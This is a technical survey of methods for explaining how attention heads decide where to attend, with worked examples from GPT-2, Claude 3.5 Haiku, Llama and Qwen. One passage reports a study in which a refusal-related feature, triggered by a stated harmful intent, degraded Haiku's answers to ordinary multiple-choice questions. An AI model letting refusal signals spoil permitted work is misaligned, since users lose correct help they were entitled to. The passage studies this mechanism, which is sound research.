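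On the first prompt in the hand-worked example, removing V would switch the target off, which gives an edge of −1. Removing A would lower the target's activation from 0.96 to 0.20, which gives an edge of −0.79. As with gradients through the softmax, the two effects add up to more than the whole activation. On the third prompt, C has already switched the target off, so the formula would divide by zero. A graph of active features would therefore leave out C's effect on the target, even though the method recomputes attention.

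The chess model also shows how several layers can contribute to one behaviour. In one position, White can checkmate by moving the queen to h7, supported by a bishop on d3. Lin and colleagues found units in layers 1, 7 and 8 that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When they cut the attention between those squares in all three units, the probability of the winning move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each unit's normal contribution, which reverses the contribution rather than just removing it, lowered the probability to 0.7%. They take this as evidence that several layers share the task, but the reversal may have put the model in a state it never reaches in play.

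By April 2026, the combination was also available for a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that researchers could generate graphs for it with "complete replacement models" from OpenMOSS, the Fudan group. Neuronpedia lists a version of these models with about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer and up to 64 active at each position.

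The graphs show Lorsa units as nodes alongside transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a unit also shows a list of the individual features and query-key feature pairs that contribute most to its attention between two positions. This list supplements the graph much as Ge and colleagues' second analysis does, and it will likewise omit a feature like C if it covers only one position.

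## Restoring query-key information in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues returned to prompts that attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns had failed to explain. They kept the model's own attention heads and added two kinds of information to the graph. Head loadings measure how much each head contributed to an edge. QK attributions divide a head's attention score into contributions from feature pairs, biases and reconstruction errors. They applied both methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied.

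### How much of an edge each head carried

The QK attributions use the same pair expansion that Ge and colleagues had applied to GPT-2 small. Finding which heads to expand was harder. The number of routes behind an edge in a transcoder graph grows exponentially with the number of layers the edge spans, so dividing a long edge among the heads that carried it soon becomes impractical.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. Information that crosses five layers then appears as a chain of five edges. Several heads can still share one edge, but with twelve heads per layer there are only twelve loadings to compute for each edge. They also considered two other ways to limit each edge to one attention layer. One was to use multi-token transcoders,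 which move each feature with a learned mixture of head patterns. The other was to train an SAE on each attention layer's output and add its features to the graph as nodes.

They rejected the first two because small errors accumulate in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominate the attributions. An SAE on the residual stream describes everything the stream contains at each layer, so its errors don't accumulate in this way.

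With residual stream SAEs, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, because the original MLP remains between two SAEs. Kamath and colleagues use gradients to estimate the MLP's part of an edge, and warn that the results may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the specific prompt. Their graphs explain attention better than transcoder graphs do, but explain MLP layers less well.

Each edge has a part that runs through attention, a part that runs through the MLP, and a part that the residual stream simply carries forward. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the attention part is

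$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\,\big(d_t^{T}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

Each term in the sum is the loading of one head $h$. The formula resembles a transcoder edge through a head, but uses the target's decoder vector $d_t$ instead of its encoder vector and multiplies by the target's activation $a_t$. Kamath and colleagues treat the SAE's encoder only as a tool for inferring which features are active, because it does not replace any part of the model. The factor $a_t$ is the same for every head, so it does not affect the heads' relative shares.

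Suppose the source feature has an activation of 4 and the target feature 1.5. If one head has an OV weight of 0.5 between them and an attention weight of 0.88, its loading is 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.88 = 2.64. A second head with an OV weight of 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.12. A researcher would expand the first head's score. A large loading requires a head to attend to the source's position and to copy the source feature in a direction that matches the target.

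### "Aunt Sally"

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The frozen-pattern graph contained a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". This edge showed that the model had copied the name, but not how the model had found it.

The head loadings traced this edge to a small set of heads. According to the QK attributions, these heads combined two heuristics, one that looks for any name and one that looks for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys, not the values, of the heads with high loadings. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

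This is good evidence that the features help determine where the heads attend, because the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. However, the intervention had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, so one head's list of pairs explains only a small part of the behaviour.

For a head to recognise "Sally" as an aunt's name, information about "Aunt" must first reach that token. The graph had many edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", most of them connecting an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. Nearly all the strong ones ran through the same heads, where query-side features for first names matched key-side features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

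Ge and colleagues had traced the equivalent step in GPT-2 small mainly to position. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter, but they left it out of their analysis. If a text contains several titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest one, but a match between "first name" and "title" would not distinguish the nearest title from the others.

### Pairs that act in parallel

One attention score can have several independent causes, as an example with a longer name shows. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". In the relevant heads, a "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides match each other. The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

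A single shared direction could not produce strong matched pairs with weak cross pairs. If the heads compared only one number from the query with one from the key, each pair's contribution would be the product of those two numbers. If two matched pairs each contributed 2, the contributions of the two cross pairs would then have to multiply to 4, for example 2 and 2, or 4 and 1. This pattern needs at least two separate comparisons, so Kamath and colleagues conclude that the table of contributions has a rank of at least two.

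They call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. Other pairs and the query-side bias also contribute. The bias combines with general name features to give these heads a constant tendency to attend to names.

### A multiple-choice question

In another prompt, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B". The frozen-pattern graph traced this answer to "B" features on the letter in the list, but it does not show how the model chose that letter.

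The head loadings again pointed to a fairly small group of heads. Their scores depended on "correct answer" features on the key side and on query-side features that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe as indicating that the model needs to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the model needs to answer a multiple-choice question.

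Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B. In two versions of the test, they also strengthened these features in the keys for A or C. The model's answer changed as they varied the features, and they regard this as confirming the mechanism.

The analysis could not fully explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features at the same token that represent 1945 as the end of the war, and from "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes hid the details of what arrived from other tokens. Explaining why the final heads attended to B also requires explaining how earlier layers identified the correct answer, which again depends partly on attention.

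The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* questions whether this mechanism is general. If the options come before the question, the model cannot mark the correct one while processing them, because the question has not yet appeared. The post tests both orders on Llama 3 models, using three combinations of model and question type with accuracy above 90% in both orders. The heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer were nearly the same in both orders, which suggests that the main mechanism does not depend on a "correct answer" feature.

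This is a good reason not to generalise from one prompt, but it does not contradict the Haiku experiments, where the question came first. The same heads may also rely on different features in the two orders, as Ge and colleagues found in GPT-2 small when they swapped the names in a "John and Mary" prompt. A list of heads cannot rule this out, a limitation noted in the post. Computing QK attributions for both orders would be a more direct test.

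### Yellow and red bananas

The clearest case for restoring query-key information is the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", but it answers "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red".

For the yellow prompt, the frozen-pattern graph traced "Yes" to "correct answer" features and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. For the red prompt, it traced "No" to features for false statements about equalities and then to a feature for discordant statements. The plausible-property and discordant-statement features both received strong input from the token "banana", much of it from generic features for nouns. Their exact inputs differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained why the two prompts activated different features.

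The head loadings showed that different heads carried these edges. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that carried the edge on the yellow prompt concordance heads, and those that carried the edge on the red prompt discordance heads. Both groups' scores depended on colour features on the query side and banana features on the key side. "Yellow" with "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" with "banana" did the opposite.

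The QK circuit thus compares the colour with the fruit, and freezing the attention pattern removes this step, which decides the answer. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type was also enough to reverse the answer, although changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger interventions. The researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct but fail only one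 to count as wrong.

The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. On "18+5=23?", a query-side feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 combined with a key-side "5" feature to raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. When the prompt contained 18+6 instead, the same query-side feature combined with "6" to produce the opposite effects. It is still unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check and exactly which information their OV circuits turn into a judgement of plausibility.

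### Competition and inhibition

In each of these cases, the QK attributions explain the attention scores but not how positions compete for attention. In the head worked through by hand, a researcher who expanded only the score of V's position would still miss feature C, which draws attention away from V.

A researcher who expands only the heads with high loadings might also miss such cases, because C reduces the head's loading for the edge from V. Kamath and colleagues still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

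Anthropic later found an inhibitory pair by comparing prompts in which the model behaved differently. Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before the question. "Correct answer" features were still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to that option.

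In those heads, a query-side feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacts negatively with key-side features for harmful content. To gauge this effect, the researchers computed interactions for 1,000 random feature pairs in one typical head. The negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below their mean, while the refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

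The key-side experiments gave less consistent results. Strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, as expected if this lowered that option's score and left more attention for the correct one. Weakening the feature on the correct option should also have helped, but did not consistently do so. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm across many layers, so changing one may not be enough. They also found that reconstruction errors interact with the refusal feature in ways they have not explained.

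### Looking at heads across many texts

A list of pairs from one prompt may not describe what a head does elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an interactive tool for checking this. It shows a head's attention on many texts and computes QK attributions for any chosen pair of positions, along with similar attributions for what the head copies. They used it to study four heads in Haiku.

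The attributions worked well for a head that performs a loose form of induction in poetry, copying as an ordinary induction head does but matching sounds instead of identical tokens. In one text, a line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". From the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and raises the score of another line break. The strongest feature pair has an "ea" sound at the end of a line on the query side and a line break after an "ee" sound on the key side.

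Another head has three unrelated behaviours. It connects line breaks to each other, pieces of a long word to each other, and pieces of a year to each other. Haiku's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder, and the head attends from the remainder back to the "1". On individual examples, the QK attributions paired a feature for the "1" with a feature for the particular remainder, which suggested a rule for all these years.

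However, when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions and attention patterns they had examined did not reveal this limit. An attribution explains a score from one text, so even an exact attribution for a text containing 1776 does not show what the head will do with 1990.

They also re-examined one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue, the head also matched a query about to produce some content with a key marking that content as relevant. The feature pairs differed from task to task, and the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature.

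These separate pairs may still amount to one behaviour. "Correct answer" features and other relevance features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. A long list of feature pairs can therefore make a head look more complicated than it is. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single function, but they looked at only a few examples and have not described the function precisely enough to test it on others.

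### A head that suppresses members of the same set

The fourth head produced the strongest result on constructed text but one of the least clear on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed to attend to items that do not belong with the others. They generated 185 sentences that list five cities as being in the same country, although one is in a different country. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

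They traced this to the geometry of the head's queries and keys. After subtracting the average query and the average key, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of foreign ones. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a mean similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

The foreign city therefore seems to receive the most attention mainly because the head suppresses the others. Suppose the foreign city scores 0 and each of the other four scores −2. The foreign city then receives 65% of the attention among the five, although nothing has raised its score. Expanding only that score would not explain the result, because the important terms are negative and belong to other positions.

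On ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved places from the same region with no obvious odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently unrelated "a", with an attention weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair matched an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on the key side. The "a" carried Zambian features because an earlier head had attended from it to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and added them at that position.

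When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08, which fits the idea that the head suppresses matching items. But across the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries is not enough to explain a weight of 0.87. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. They also note that they examined one query and one key at a time, so their method would miss any rule that depends on competition among keys. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind a higher score.

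### Training a model to use fewer attention connections

One can also simplify the problem by changing the model so that fewer scores need an explanation. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of existing models with a gate $G_{ij}$ on every attention weight:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

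The gate is either 0 or 1, and a higher attention score makes it more likely to be open. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original value. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2 small, compared with 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, a larger open model, compared with 2.25 originally.

After this training, the average head used only 0.22% of its possible connections between positions in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. On a prompt where GPT-2 must copy a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the correct answer, but only nine in the sparse version.

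They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. They measured how much of each edge disappeared when they removed all the routes through one head, or through one pair of positions in that head, whereas Kamath and colleagues restricted edges to one layer. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. Because a closed gate contributes exactly zero, they could skip most of the calculations, which cut the time for each graph from several hours to several minutes.

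For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads carried 80% of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues then measured how other features affected the queries and keys of these five heads. Features for tokens in brackets affected the queries most, while features for "opposite" and "large" affected the keys.

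They consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku for a French version of the prompt, but the two results match only loosely. In Haiku, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large", and suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a weaker effect. In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features acted through the keys instead.

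The number of position pairs falls by a factor of 16.1, so a researcher has fewer scores to expand, but each score may still contain as many feature pairs as before. The graphs also describe the retrained model, which may solve a task differently from the original even though its loss is almost the same. Positions still compete with each other because the softmax includes every position that the query can attend to. A position with a closed gate supplies no information but can still reduce the weights of the others.

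## Low-dimensional subspaces of the query-key matrix

Some researchers start from the head's own matrix, $M = W_Q^{T} W_K$, instead of expanding a score into pairs of features from a dictionary. In GPT-2 small this matrix is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, so a score can always be written as a sum of at most 64 products.

### Writing a score as 64 products

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of terms, each of which links one direction on the query side to one direction on the key side with a fixed strength. For a head in GPT-2 small, this gives

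$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions $v_k$, and each $u_k$ interacts only with its corresponding $v_k$. Jermyn and colleagues had tried to train features with this one-to-one pairing. SVD provides such pairs exactly and without training, but the directions are not guaranteed to be meaningful.

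Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied the formula to GPT-2 small on "John and Mary" prompts. For a given pair of tokens, a few terms were typically large and positive, while the others roughly cancelled. They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise. For example, if the terms were 6, 3, 2, −1.5 and −0.5, the last three would be noise, and the first two would account for the whole score of 9. In GPT-2 small, this rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. It also kept few terms on ordinary text.

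The number of terms varies with what a head does. A head that attends to the preceding token relied mainly on one term, and an S-inhibition head used about six. A head that finds earlier copies of the current token used many, as we would expect if it has to compare whole token identities. He et al. had likewise found that Lorsa performed badly with fewer query-key dimensions than the original heads.

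To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head writes along the directions that remain, keep the heads with the largest contributions, and repeat the analysis on those heads. They traced 256 prompts, starting from three name movers. In the most frequent part of the resulting graph, 52% of the heads belonged to the circuit that earlier research found by patching, and the graph included 69% of that circuit's heads. When they kept all 64 terms, the known connections did not stand out because too many heads had large contributions.

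Removing the part of a head's output that lies along these directions harmed the model's performance for almost all the edges tested, and doubling that part generally improved it. This supports the claim that the directions carry information the model uses. However, the rule for separating signal from noise keeps only positive terms, so it discards terms that lower a score. It also explains why one score is high without comparing it with the scores of other positions.

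### Relative attention

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, addressed the comparison between positions. They look for the fewest earlier components, writing into the smallest subspace, without which a head would not have attended to a given position. The softmax makes it hard to divide responsibility among the components. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster about this work, therefore replace the attention weight with relative attention, the difference between one position's score and the average score of the others:

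$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{k \le i,\; k \ne j} s_{ik}$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it can be divided exactly among singular directions. It can also be divided exactly among earlier components if either the query or the keys are held fixed. Anything that raises every score equally cancels out. A position's relative attention also depends on the scores of competing positions. On the third prompt for the hand-worked head, position 1 scores 2 and position 2 scores 4, so the relative attention of position 1 is −2. Feature C contributes to this value only through the score of position 2.

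With two positions, relative attention determines the attention weight exactly. With three or more it does not:

| Score of position 1 | Scores of the other two positions | Relative attention of position 1 | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and −10 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 and −14 | 7 | 0.12 |

Relative attention weights all the competing scores equally, whereas the softmax is dominated by the high ones. In the second row, the very low score of −14 offsets the high competing score of 4. The approximation is best when all the scores are close together, but the heads that researchers most want to explain usually concentrate on a few positions, which requires scores that are further apart.

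A position that receives more than an even share of the attention always has positive relative attention. Its exponentiated score is above the average exponentiated score, which is at least as large as the exponential of the average score, so its own score must be above average. Removing contributions until relative attention reaches zero therefore ensures that the position receives no more than an even share. The converse does not hold. In the table's second row, position 1 already receives less than a third of the attention while its relative attention is still 7. A method that continues to zero can therefore remove components that made no difference to whether the head attended there.

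Franco and Crovella find a circuit by selecting the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the total relative attention. They then select the smallest set of earlier components whose contributions along those directions add up to the same total. They also found signals that direct attention to an attention sink, a position that absorbs attention a head doesn't need elsewhere. On the name task, these signals were on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2-2B.

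### Removing signals through the real softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) analyzes the attention weight itself instead of the linear substitute. Its method, ACC++, treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. It calculates what each candidate adds to the scores of all the positions and uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen attention weight. It then removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

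ACC++ searches for query-side and key-side signals separately. It removes a key-side signal from every position that the query can attend to, so the calculation includes the signal's effect on competing positions.

Removing signals cumulatively also helps identify redundant ones. In the earlier example of two equal contributions to a score of 10, removing either one alone barely changes the attention weight. With a threshold of 0.6, ACC++ would then remove the second and include both in the circuit.

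The resulting graphs are much smaller than those from the 2025 method. These are the averages for the name task:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues attribute many of the extra components to the linear substitute. But the comparison uses ACC++'s own test, so it shows only that those components were not needed to bring attention below the threshold, not how well the smaller graph explains the model's answer. They set the threshold for each model and dataset using a rule of thumb.

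ACC++ could still miss feature C in the head from the hand-worked example. It starts from components that directly affect the answer and traces the positions they attend to strongly. On the third prompt, C would appear as a reason the head attends to position 2, but the head adds so little to the target that a trace might never reach the head.

Franco and colleagues used language models to describe the signals and judge the descriptions. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on strong examples than on random ones. By this criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test distinguishes a recognisable pattern from noise, but a vague description could pass it. Gemma is by far the largest of the three models, so its low figure is a reason for caution about larger models.

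### Different circuits for the same task

Because ACC++ needs only one forward pass per prompt, Franco and colleagues could trace many prompts and group the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which followed the wording of the sentence, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then". An average circuit over all these prompts would hide the differences.

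The groups in GPT-2 small differ most clearly in the signals that reach head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and this mark matches a signal at the last position. When the correct name comes first, this cue is unavailable, and the head receives more general signals about parallel structure. Ge and colleagues had found a similar difference with SAE features, including one for an entity that follows "and". Agreement between two quite different methods makes it more likely that the difference is in the model and not an artefact of either method.

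In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components but often connected them through different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between circuit distance and syntactic distance, though this was measured over only six pairs of languages.

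### Keeping one matrix with biases and rotary encoding

The decomposition assumes that an attention score is computed by multiplying a fixed matrix by a residual stream vector on each side. With trained biases or rotary position encoding, scores no longer have this form. In 2024, Franco and Crovella handled biases by adding an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to every vector and enlarging the matrix to match. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes the simpler treatment in ACC++, which moves both the biases and the position encoding into the vectors.

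For a query bias $b_Q$, one finds a vector $c_Q$ in the residual stream that the query matrix maps to that bias, so that $W_Q c_Q = b_Q$. Adding $c_Q$ to $x_i$ then has the same effect as adding the bias to the query. The same step gives $c_K$ for the key bias, and the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = (x_i + c_Q)^{T} M\,(x_j + c_K)$$

Rotary encoding multiplies the query by a rotation $R_i$ and the key by a rotation $R_j$. One can apply an equivalent change to the residual stream first. Define

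$$T_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q, \qquad U_j = W_K^{+} R_j W_K$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which here satisfies $W W^{+} = I$. Then $W_Q T_i x_i = R_i W_Q x_i$, which is exactly the rotated query. With both biases and rotation, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \big(T_i(x_i + c_Q)\big)^{T} M\, \big(U_j(x_j + c_K)\big)$$

Each head now needs only one SVD. The algebra requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, and the calculation is numerically reliable only if both are well-conditioned. Franco and colleagues checked both conditions in the three models above.

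The position dependence remains, because the same feature now points in a different direction at each position. A singular direction may therefore align with one feature at one position and a different feature at another.

### Contrastive covariances

A researcher who wants to know whether a head matches one particular property can look for the subspace directly. Lee and colleagues compare a query $q$ with two kinds of key. A positive key $k^{+}$ matches the query in the property of interest, and a negative key $k^{-}$ does not. They average the table of products between the query's and key's coordinates for each kind, then subtract:

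$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{T}\big]$$

If the two kinds of key are otherwise alike, every other source of correlation cancels. Take an invented head with two dimensions, where the first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the category and the second carries unrelated information. Suppose the products of the first coordinates average 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others, while those of the second coordinates average 0.3 in both cases and the cross products average zero. Then

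$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the first coordinate remains. In a real head, an SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the query-side and key-side directions for the property. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta C$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the property occupies.

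Lee and colleagues tested this on single heads trained on synthetic data. Each of 16 items contained two hidden variables and a label, and the head had to find the item whose variables matched the query. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold both. Swapping the correct item's key coordinates with another item's in both variables' subspaces moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

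When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions and the estimates failed. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it often split a variable into independent coordinates. Therefore, the subspace a researcher asks about is not always the unit the head uses.

They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that, given a list and a category, attend to the items in that category. In Llama, fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each produced a single direction. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the five-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions moved attention to items from another category far more effectively than swapping them in a random subspace, but did not move all of it. Other properties of the items probably also affect the scores.

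Lee and colleagues also examined how models keep track of which object is in which box. Given "the hat is in box O" and "the jam is in box Z", a model asked about the jam can find its box by the jam's place in the sequence or by the word "jam" itself. To isolate the first, they compared boxes at the queried object's place with boxes at other places, shuffling the order between prompts. To isolate the second, they changed the object in the question and compared the original object's box with the replacement's. The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the word subspace nine or ten. Swapping coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

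Since the score is linear in the query when the keys are fixed, they could also divide each score into an order part, a word part and a remainder:

$$q\cdot k = q_{\text{order}}\cdot k + q_{\text{word}}\cdot k + q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k$$

They illustrate this with one sentence, in which the word part contributes more than the order part and some of the score remains unexplained. One sentence is not enough to estimate how much of a head's scores the two subspaces generally explain. The division also depends on which part is removed first, because the subspaces can overlap. Only the query is split, so the order part includes any interaction between order information in the query and unrelated information in the key.

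### Directions compared with feature pairs

The two descriptions of a head are closely connected. Substituting the SVD into the formula for a pair weight gives

$$w_{pq} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot d_p)(v_k \cdot d_q)$$

so every pair weight combines the same 64 pairs of directions, however large the dictionary is. Singular directions avoid the repetition that arises when a head's weights map several features close together, and they cannot miss part of a score because an SAE reconstructed the residual stream badly.

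The disadvantage of singular directions is that one direction can mix several features. A sparse feature is either inactive or positive, but a coordinate along a singular direction can have either sign. A query coordinate of −2 and a key coordinate of −3 contribute as much to the attention score as coordinates of 2 and 3, so one direction can support two unrelated matches. Singular directions must also be perpendicular to each other, while the properties a head compares need not lie along perpendicular directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) acknowledge that earlier work lacked sound justification for assuming this alignment. They demonstrate it in a model whose features they can observe directly, and derive conditions under which it should be expected.

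Each term is still a product of two activations. ACC++ holds the keys fixed to find query-side signals and the queries fixed to find key-side ones, so its edges, like QK attributions, describe a single prompt. Unlike a transcoder graph, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.
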